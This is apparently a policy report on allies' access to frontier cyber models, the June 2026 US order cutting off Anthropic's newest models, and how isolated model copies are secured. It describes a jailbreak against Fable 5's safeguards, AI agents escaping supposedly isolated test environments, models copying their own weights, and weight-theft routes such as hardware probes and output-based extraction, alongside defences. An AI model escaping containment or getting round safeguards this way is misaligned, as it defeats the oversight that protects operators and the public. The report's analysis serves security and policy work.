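A later version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms of the programme's two other tiers. Defense Access covers work such as investigating intrusions and analysing malicious software. Both individuals and organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access is for teams that attack systems with permission to find weaknesses. Government teams can apply for it, and each organisation can have up to 75 users. Anthropic describes joint review with the American government only for Specialized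 Access.

An ally's power company or cyber agency may therefore be able to get a Mythos model without a case-by-case American review. Anthropic accepts CHECK, a British government accreditation, as evidence from testing firms, which suggests that it expects foreign applicants. But the terms do not show which allies Anthropic has approved, and the company can withdraw access if it sees a breach of its policies.

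Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) prices the model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of what Glasswing members were to pay for Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that business customers outside the verification programme can also use the model through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, and that AISI tested the underlying model before release. This testing is better evidence that Anthropic had resumed sharing unreleased models with Britain than the Telegraph's October report.

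OpenAI has also kept its strongest cyber model for a smaller group. GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for authorised searches for software flaws. OpenAI gave it first to selected customers in Daybreak Red, its tier for penetration testing and similar work, and planned to extend it to all approved customers in that tier over the following weeks. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* names Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, all American, as early users.

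OpenAI's statement about NATO came twelve days later and referred to "advanced cybersecurity models". That could mean GPT-6 Cyber or an older model, so it is unclear whether the alliance has the specialised version of Astra. OpenAI is also backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. The programme could help poorer allies if they are eligible.

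### What the models found, and who checked

Anthropic's best-known result from Glasswing is that about 50 partners together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks, according to a May update to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Some partners also reported their own results. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not report any outside check of the total.

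Anthropic separately used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of the flaws it reported as high or critical. Six independent security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, examined 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6 per cent) were real flaws, but only 1,094 (62.4 per cent) deserved the high or critical rating. The model was good at finding real flaws but often overstated how serious they were.

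When Anthropic published the figures, it had reported 530 serious flaws to software maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them. Anthropic said that many of the reports were recent and that it was probably missing some repairs. But it also said that several maintainers were short of staff and that some had asked it to slow down.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Cyber have had less outside checking. The company says the model helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and that 588 of them were previously unknown. International Business Times Australia notes that independent verification is limited. Mozilla did give a high severity rating to 81 Firefox flaws that OpenAI found with the model.

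*UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that British government departments had used frontier models to find more than 400 flaws by June. This is far below Anthropic's figure, but it shows more directly what an allied government can do with access, because the departments found the flaws themselves.

### Does narrow access protect the allies left out?

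The main argument for keeping the group small is that a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and every new member adds accounts that someone could steal or misuse. A small group also gives the makers of widely used software time to fix it before other strong models arrive. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

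Allies benefit from those repairs even if they have no access themselves. A Portuguese ministry that runs Windows and Firefox gets the same updates as an American agency. This is a good reason to have started with the companies that make such software.

The ministry is still exposed until the repair arrives. In May Anthropic knew of 455 serious flaws in open-source software that it had reported but had not seen repaired, and another 827 that it had confirmed but not yet reported. The outside firms that checked the flaws also knew about many of them. The usual practice is to keep such flaws secret for up to 90 days to protect users while the maintainers work on repairs. Most American users did not know about the flaws either. An ally would have good reason to ask whether any American agency saw the findings early, which Anthropic did not say in its update.

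An ally can also remain exposed after a patch is released. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, and then attack anyone who has not updated. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports an ENISA survey in which 45 per cent of IT service providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. Access to Mythos would not have solved that problem, and many European organisations would probably benefit more from faster updating than from a better model.

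The objection to narrow access is strongest for software that an ally writes for itself. No American company will scan a Portuguese tax system or the code that links a country's hospitals unless someone gives the company access. If the country's own agency cannot use a strong model, flaws in that software may stay hidden until an attacker uses one to find them.

Anthropic's argument about the shortage of people to make repairs is also weaker here. An agency that scans its own code can repair that code itself, whereas more scanning of open-source software would send more reports to volunteers who are already overwhelmed. Anthropic noted this difference when it reported that users of Claude Security, mostly businesses working on their own software, had fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, much faster than the open-source maintainers could. The British departments' work suggests that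 governments can do the same.

There was a good case for a small group in April, when the first task was to repair software that almost everyone uses. Leaving out a competent allied cyber agency became harder to justify once Anthropic had admitted about 200 organisations, because a few more well-protected members would have added little to the risk of theft. By then OpenAI was also offering Europe a rival model, so a refusal by Anthropic did less to limit the spread of these capabilities.

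Misuse by the ally itself is a more serious worry. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that also carries out cyber operations abroad, and Canada and Australia have similar arrangements. A flaw that the defensive staff find in a foreign product could help colleagues who want to break into it. Anthropic can ask an agency to promise to use the model only for defence, and retained data may reveal some violations of that promise. But Anthropic cannot see what the agency does with a list of flaws after the model produces it.

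## The American order that cut allies off in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop supplying its two newest models to foreigners. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days and is the clearest case so far of the American government cutting allies off from a frontier model. The department's legal power to issue the order was doubtful.

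### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

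On the Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials that his researchers had got the new model to give them information about cyberattacks that it should have withheld. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites an unnamed source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback. Officials then had tense calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* relays Politico's account of them, in which the government's side called export controls "a last resort".

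The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, required Anthropic to get an individual licence before supplying either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. That term covers organisations incorporated outside the United States and people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents, so it included some of Anthropic's own staff.

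Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models kept working, presumably including the older Mythos Preview.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in Annex A. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Anthropic described the approved recipients as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. France's cyber agency therefore apparently still had no access to Mythos 5, even though a French engineer at a listed American company could use it again.

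The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Allies waited longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic had restored it to the approved American organisations but was still coordinating with the government over its other Glasswing partners, at home and abroad. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply these partners, but it was still waiting for the government's agreement. On 2 July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the Glasswing expansion was continuing and that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models.

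### Was remote use an export?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses an "is-informed" letter to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The bureau can send the letter confidentially and without first publishing a rule, so it can quickly stop a shipment that officials think will reach someone who should not have it.

Lutnick's letter relied on two powers, which Mayer Brown lawyers describe in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* on Mondaq. The first is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An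 export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power before.

The regulation was an odd basis for an order that covered Canadians and Britons. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation applies to a defined set of countries, and that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown's lawyers knew of no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person.

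A more basic difficulty is that nothing had obviously been exported, since someone in London who uses Fable 5 never receives the weights or the source code. The bureau had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that such remote use is not an export. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and the bureau still had them on its website in June. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it.

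The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, under which a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national on American soil is legally considered to have exported it to that person's home country. An Anthropic engineer who works directly with the weights probably receives the technology, but an ordinary user does not. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release.

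The department's best reply would be that supplying a model's answers in bulk comes close to supplying the model, because the answers can be used to train a rival. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing it. But the regulations exclude finished programs from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from a program to its source code. If that possibility does not make a program a controlled release, distillation is a weak reason to treat a chatbot's answers as one.

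Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled item. This avoids the argument about release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the two models as a whole and did not identify any such answers or items.

The order's legal basis was weak under the existing rules. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, called export controls a blunt tool for models whose weights stay in the United States while people everywhere use them. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The Commerce Department lifted it a week later, so Legion no longer needed an urgent ruling.

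### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

The letter's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. It gave no evidence that any had tried.

Officials gave reporters other reasons. One told the Financial Times that fixing the jailbreak, the method Amazon had found for getting round Fable 5's safeguards, could end the dispute, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that another official spoke on the first day about hardening the government's own national security systems, which the official thought could happen within weeks.

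If the order was meant to address a gap in the safeguards, everyone could have the model back once Anthropic closed it, but if it was meant to give American defenders a head start, allies would have to wait however good the safeguards were. The partial release of 26 June fits the second explanation, since American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. So does the reported request in September that AISI test new models only after the American government had.

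Some observers suspected a political motive, because Anthropic was already in litigation with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. The administration said the order was unrelated to the litigation. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cast doubt on this by writing on X that "every passing day" proved him right to have thrown the company out. But his post is weak evidence of why Lutnick acted, because Hegseth did not issue the order, and officials and company executives said the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's most advanced models.

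In its first reply, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that if a weakness of this size justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

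Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. It confirmed that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but found that every other model it tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. These were the company's own tests, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts took its side in an open letter. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the same Commerce Department that had issued the order, tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

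*Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, found this reply awkward because Anthropic had promoted the model as exceptionally dangerous and then argued that a way around its safeguards gave attackers nothing new. The two claims are compatible if the jailbreak gave access to only a small part of the model's capabilities, as Anthropic's later tests suggest.

The reply is less complete for Mythos 5. Anthropic says this model finds and exploits software flaws better than any other, and its users don't need a jailbreak to use that ability. A government could reasonably worry about a hostile intelligence service getting access to it, regardless of what Amazon had found in Fable 5. But Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to a few trusted partners, and the order treated them the same as Fable 5's anonymous public users.

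The two sides agreed on a technical fix and some promises. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique. It blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also stops more harmless coding requests than before.

### How the allies were treated

British ministers spent the weekend after the order asking the White House to restore access, according to a Telegraph story repeated in The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* and City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. An unnamed source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain.

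That remark is weaker evidence of a refusal than it sounds, because the source was making a prediction to a newspaper, and City AM still described the White House as "poised" to reject the request. The prediction turned out to be right. Officials had indicated that they would rather relax the order for everyone than make an exception for one country, and Fable 5 returned to all countries at once. Chandler (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*, reported on 22 June that the EU was also lobbying for an exemption.

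When British users lost access to Fable 5, it had been on sale for three days and Anthropic's older models still worked, so they could hardly have come to depend on it. The Next Web nevertheless wrote that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers had built it into their work and lost it without warning. The British worry was mainly about future blocks. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, argued that frequent blocks would keep British companies that build on American models permanently behind their American rivals. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, stressed defence, because drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity now use the most capable models. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access, according to the Russian-language news site Minval Politika.

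G7 leaders met in Évian, France, three days after the order. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the loss of Mythos and Fable was what can happen "with overreliance on certain models" (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026)). He compared it to the 2008 financial crisis, when many institutions depended on the same flawed models. The EU said the decision showed its need for "technological sovereignty" (Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*). The European Commission added that security was a shared problem and that measures should not discriminate against partners.

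At the summit's opening dinner, several delegations talked to Lutnick about giving "trusted partners" wider access to advanced models. One diplomatic source said the partners could be countries or companies, according to Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*. Eleven days later, Lutnick used the same phrase in his letter of 26 June, but Anthropic says he applied it to American organisations.

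The EU had little time to use Mythos before the order. In mid-June, the Irish Times reported that the Commission had only recently gained access from Anthropic. The order probably also held up ENISA's tests, but it cannot explain the whole delay until September, because the EU and Anthropic had been talking for weeks before it.

### Closing the chokepoint to friends

Political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They observed that global networks, such as those for payments and data, tend to run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch the traffic that passes through it and can also use it as a chokepoint by shutting others out. In 2012, for example, the United States and the European Union had Iranian banks cut off from SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments.

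Frontier models look like a good chokepoint because a few American companies control the best ones, and Lutnick affected users in every country with one letter to one of those companies. But a chokepoint is useful only if the state can block the people it wants to exclude and they have no good way around it.

One argument for including allies in a ban is that a control that exempts them is too easy to evade to be worth having. A Chinese intelligence officer can set up a front company in Rotterdam, steal a British engineer's login or pay a contractor with a Canadian passport. Someone who wants to distil the model can spread the questions over many accounts in many countries. If Washington exempts thirty allies, it leaves all these routes open, and the developer has to recognise thirty nationalities when it could not reliably recognise one.

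This argument has some force for Fable 5, which almost anyone could sign up to use, but much less for Mythos 5, where Anthropic chose each recipient. On 26 June, Lutnick accepted that the government could manage the risk by naming the organisations allowed access, and he let their foreign employees use the model. A vetted Dutch or Australian cyber agency seems no more likely to leak access than a large American company with staff from dozens of countries. Front companies can also be American, so checking each organisation's security and ownership would address diversion more directly than checking its nationality.

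The order also cut off Americans, which a well-designed chokepoint would not do. SWIFT can identify the bank that sent each message, so it can block an Iranian bank without blocking a German one. Anthropic lacked equivalent information about its users. It has since begun to vet every organisation that applies for its strongest cyber access, so it could now cut off foreign organisations without cutting off American ones. A second order on Mythos would harm the United States less than the first, so allies should probably consider one more likely.

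The opposing argument is that a ban which ignores alliances sends allies to other suppliers. The Trump administration has a programme to promote exports of American AI. Dean Ball, who used to advise the administration on AI, told Axios that removing the best models from all foreign use so abruptly showed the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant" to decision makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). An ally that expects to lose access again has a reason to pay for a worse model that it can keep. Farrell and Newman anticipated that states that fear a chokepoint would try to build a way round it.

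Allies had poor alternatives in 2026. They could move from Anthropic to OpenAI, but OpenAI is subject to the same American law. France's Mistral, the leading European developer, was reportedly seeking money in June at a valuation about one-fortieth of Anthropic's. Britain had a £500 million fund for domestic AI, less than the expected cost of a single large training run.

That leaves Chinese models with freely downloadable weights, which no government can recall once an ally has copied them. The best of these in July was Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. In a second test, on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the most capable closed models did so for about twenty of the flaws. An allied cyber agency that switched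 to Kimi K3 would miss flaws that an attacker with a better model could find. It would also have to trust a Chinese developer, and Woodward and Rogoyski consider this option more politically exposed than people usually assume.

So allies cannot stop relying on American models soon, at least for the hardest cyber work, and the United States can still cut off their access. For routine government tasks, a model several months behind may be good enough, and a copy has the advantage that nobody can switch it off. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller states to negotiate guaranteed access to the best models while running others on their own computers.

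The allies' later actions support this mixed picture. By November NATO and several European agencies were using OpenAI's cyber models under formal arrangements, so the order had not caused a rush away from American suppliers. The damage is likely to come more slowly, as governments decide what to build into systems they expect to use for ten or twenty years. Washington could easily underrate the harm of sending another such letter, because it would have trouble tracing a contract lost in 2030 to the one it sent in 2026.

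### What Washington could still do

Lutnick's letter of 30 June conditionally withdrew the licence requirement. Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that the letter set no criteria for reimposing it and gave no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Allied governments are not parties to these promises, but they could lose access to a model because of a disagreement between Anthropic and Washington.

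The promise to report malicious activity also gives the American government some of the second power Farrell and Newman described, the power to watch. If an ally's authorised search for software flaws looked like an attack, Anthropic might report it to American officials.

The US government could also limit access without a licence order. On 26 June, the day of the partial release, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers at the government's request. Spencer Fane describes them as "approved customers", but OpenAI said only, in a statement quoted by Mayer Brown's lawyers, that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", so it is unclear whether officials approved each name or simply saw the list. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step towards wider release and said that such government reviews were not sustainable.

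The formal policy was supposed to be voluntary. Trump had postponed an earlier executive order on reporting new models because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. The version he issued on 2 June rejected any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. It lets developers give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. The order gave national security and cyber officials 60 days to develop classified tests for deciding which models it covers. It also set up a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to share information about software flaws.

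The licence requirement for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came ten days later. When Lutnick lifted it, he wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. The executive order had said the government would not require approval before release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it was undercutting global safety and governance.

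An ally that bases its plans on the June executive order could therefore lose access unexpectedly. The order describes a voluntary review lasting a month at most, but the Commerce Department has shown that it will stop foreign access within hours when officials are worried enough.

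## How an isolated copy is built and secured

The June 2026 order took effect within hours because Anthropic could switch its models off, which it could not have done to a copy on an ally's closed network. The supplier of such a copy has to build in the protections before delivery, because it has little control over the copy afterwards.

The best-documented isolated copies belong to the American government. They are an imperfect guide to what an ally might receive, because an American developer has less reason to worry that its own government will copy the weights or pass them to someone else.

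### The American government's own copies

In May 2024 Microsoft announced that it had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 in Azure Government Top Secret, a cloud for classified work. This cloud is air-gapped, meaning no network connects it to the outside world. According to Fortune (2024), a Microsoft executive said that no major language model had run fully separated from the internet before. McKay reports in *Microsoft Deploys Secure, Air-Gapped GPT-4 AI Model for US Intelligence Agencies* that the work took 18 months and included an overhaul of a supercomputer in Iowa.

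Officials could not use the model for secret work until the government accredited it. In DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024), Microsoft's William Chappell declined to predict when that would happen. He also said that customers could add their own data and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. But he worried that a model that learned from users' questions during ordinary use might later reveal those questions, Quartz (2024) reported.

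In May 2025, OpenAI staff accompanied by armed guards brought the weights of o3, then the company's newest reasoning model, to Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. They carried the weights in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, and installed the model on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. Scientists at Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, use it as a chatbot from their desktop computers.

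Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) wrote on 28 August that Venado had moved to a classified network "earlier this year", while Vox dates the move to August. If Vox is right, the weights spent about three months on a machine that scientists were still using for general research.

Delivery was much faster for o3 than for GPT-4. Microsoft announced the top-secret version of GPT-4 about 14 months after the model's public release, whereas o3 reached Los Alamos about a month after its release. Even so, OpenAI had already released GPT-5 by the time the laboratory announced that o3 was running on the classified network.

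Anthropic's isolated copies are the Claude Gov models. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) that agencies at the highest level of U.S. national security were already using them. A person familiar with the product said the models could run in top-secret environments, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). TechRadar reports that Anthropic modified them to "refuse less" when they handle classified material. A developer has to decide how readily a copy will refuse requests before delivering it, because the developer cannot adjust the copy later.

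While the government still suspected Anthropic of keeping a back door into these copies, it told the San Francisco court that an audit was under way, S&P Global reports. The government later dropped the claim, so the auditors presumably found no back door.

OpenAI negotiated different terms. The Pentagon cancelled a $200 million contract with Anthropic and then made a deal with OpenAI, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). OpenAI said in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it would run and update its own safeguards in the classified deployment, and that OpenAI employees with security clearances would stay involved. It would supply the model only through a cloud, not on "edge devices", meaning equipment in the field such as drones. OpenAI argued that it could then check for itself whether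 the department was respecting the contract's limits.

OpenAI published this account of its own contract the day after the deal, when it had good reason to present its terms as stricter than Anthropic's. The account does not explain how the monitoring would work on an air-gapped network. An update in March added that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement, so the terms did not cover some of the most secretive users.

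On 1 May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (*Classified Networks AI Agreements*). Anthropic was not among them, after a dispute with the department that DefenseScoop (2026) describes as the background to the deals. The networks include Impact Level 6, which handles information classified up to secret (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026), and Impact Level 7, for more sensitive systems. OpenAI said it would keep control of its safeguards, but the department did not say whether the other companies would.

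An ally could ask for a copy on Anthropic's terms or on OpenAI's. Anthropic's arrangement keeps the ally's activity private, so only the ally can notice misuse. OpenAI's gives the developer some oversight, but the ally would have to let an American company's employees observe the work of its most secret agencies.

### Who might take the model

A foreign intelligence service has good reason to steal the weights of a frontier model, because stealing them costs far less than training a model. An air gap blocks the easiest route, the internet. But people still carry software and data into a closed network, and an attacker can hide malicious code in what they carry. The Stuxnet worm reached the computers of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz this way, probably on a USB drive, even though the plant had no internet connection.

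An insider at the host could steal the weights more easily than an outsider could. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized portable drive. Edward Snowden copied large numbers of secret files while working as a contractor for the NSA, which had more experience guarding secrets than most cloud companies do.

The recipient government might also copy the weights, even without hostile motives, if it fears another cut-off. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* sees holding the weights as a source of independence from vendors, and that independence could tempt a government to break its promise not to copy them. The recipient is the hardest thief to stop because it owns the building, employs the guards and can take as long as it likes. The air gap also prevents the developer from seeing what the recipient does.

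Someone could tamper with the hardware on its way to the data centre or after it arrives. For example, a technician could add a component that records data as it passes between a processor and its memory.

Finally, a thief can imitate the model without access to its weights by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. The imitation is usually weaker than the original, but whoever trained it has full control over it.

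### Building the copy

The developer first encrypts the weights, so a stolen drive contains only scrambled data. The developer sends the decryption key separately, and only after checking the machine that will run the model.

That check is remote attestation, a cryptographic proof that a distant machine runs the approved hardware and software. It depends on a secret signing key that the manufacturer builds into each processor. As the machine starts, it computes a fingerprint of each piece of software it loads, and any change to the software changes its fingerprint. The developer sends the machine a new random number each time, so that nobody can reuse an old report, and the processor signs a report containing that number and the fingerprints. The developer verifies the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with its approved list. If both checks pass,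 the developer sends the decryption key in a form that only the approved software on that machine can read.

An air-gapped machine cannot contact the developer's key server. Staff can instead carry the report out and the key in, or the developer can put a tamper-resistant key server inside the closed network. The second option is quicker but leaves the keys in the recipient's building.

The machine should decrypt the weights only inside memory protected by confidential computing, which is hardware that shields data even from the machine's operator. An administrator can restart the machine or delete the model, but if they try to read the weights, they get either encrypted data or nothing. Nvidia has offered this feature on its AI chips since the H100, and commercial cloud companies rent out machines that have it. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* proposed in 2024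 that weights should stay encrypted until they reach an approved chip.

Confidential computing works less well against someone who can open the server. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they attached a probe to a server's memory connections. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they extracted the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestation reports. An attacker with these keys can make an unprotected machine look like an approved one, and the researchers showed that this also undermined the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. On AMD processors, they extracted cryptographic keys from software running inside protected virtual machines, but not the attestation key. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of confidential computing.

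Confidential computing can stop a dishonest administrator who logs in remotely, but an allied government that holds the copy may well get round it if it has a hardware laboratory and a month to work. The supplier could add sealed cases, cameras and sensors that erase the keys when someone opens a server. International nuclear inspectors already use seals and cameras to detect tampering in other countries' facilities. These measures would make copying slower and easier to detect, but would probably not stop a determined state.

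The next step is an inference-only interface, through which users can send prompts and receive answers but cannot export the weights or retrain the model. It should also hide the exact probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. Carlini and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), used such outputs to recover one layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They recovered only part of each model, but showed that a service can leak weights through its normal answers. Microsoft's offer to let top-secret customers fine-tune GPT-4 suggests that at least one American copy allowed more than inference. Fine-tuning is useful to an agency with specialised work, but it can also weaken a model's refusals.

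An interface that returns only text would also be too limited for cyber defence, where a model needs to run programs and test its ideas. In 2026 AI agents got out of several test environments that their developers had thought were isolated, so an isolated copy must also contain the model's own actions. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work at or with Los Alamos, consider a powerful system outside human control a possible threat to the American state. Their paper, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, cites research on models' potential to copy their own weights elsewhere. A sensible precaution is to run the model's programs on a separate computer that has no login details for the machines holding the weights.

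Under two-person control, no one can release a key, replace the software or open a server without a second person's approval, which makes theft by a single insider harder. If both people work for the recipient government, the rule does little to stop that government from copying the model. The supplier could require one of them to represent the developer or the American government, but the ally would then need a foreigner's permission to repair its own servers.

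Local logs record who used the model and what they asked. Each new entry can include a fingerprint of the previous one, so that an administrator can't alter or delete an entry without breaking the chain. The supplier might be allowed to check that the chain is intact without reading the prompts. This check would reveal tampering, but not whether the requests were acceptable.

Updates should come in through a one-way link. A common version, called a data diode, uses an optical fibre with a transmitter on the outside and only a receiver on the inside, so data has no physical path out. The developer signs each new version and the recipient tests it before use. Because an update could be used for sabotage, the recipient should keep the right to refuse it.

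The table separates what is publicly known about the American copies from what exists elsewhere or remains a proposal.

| Measure | Public evidence from American classified copies | Status elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted transfer | Guards delivered o3 in locked cases; no public confirmation of encryption | Standard practice for sensitive files |
| Attestation before key release | None | Available in commercial clouds |
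| Decryption only in protected memory | None | Available in commercial clouds |
| Inference-only interface | Chat access at Los Alamos; Microsoft also offered fine-tuning of GPT-4 | Normal for most API customers |
| Cap on outgoing data | None | Anthropic reported early use in its own systems in 2025 |
| Two-person control of the weights | None | Anthropic reported using it in its own systems in 2025 |
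| Local logs | Claude Gov scores prompts for risk, and Anthropic cannot see the scores | Common; joint inspection by supplier and recipient is only a proposal |
| One-way updates | The department receives and tests whole new Claude models; no public confirmation of one-way hardware | Long established on secure networks |

Agencies do not usually publish the security details of top-secret networks, so some of these measures may be in use without public evidence. The measures with the least evidence are mostly those that would protect the weights from the recipient. This would make sense if developers trusted the American government with the weights. An ally could not assume that it would get a copy on the same terms.

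### What a slow link can and cannot stop

Weights are very large and written answers are small, so a supplier can limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the model. Take a model with a trillion weights at one byte, or eight bits, each:

1,000,000,000,000 weights × 8 bits = 8 trillion bits

8 trillion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days

With a cap of 1 megabit a second, a thief would therefore need about 93 days to send out the whole model. An ordinary data-centre link of 10 gigabits a second could carry it in 13 minutes. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, would take about 259 days under the cap if stored the same way.

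The thief would also have to use the entire link the whole time, which would crowd out real users' answers and probably lead someone to investigate. A more careful thief who used only a tenth of the link would need two and a half years, by which time the model would be badly out of date. Anthropic described this advantage in May 2025, when it said it had begun to limit outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights.

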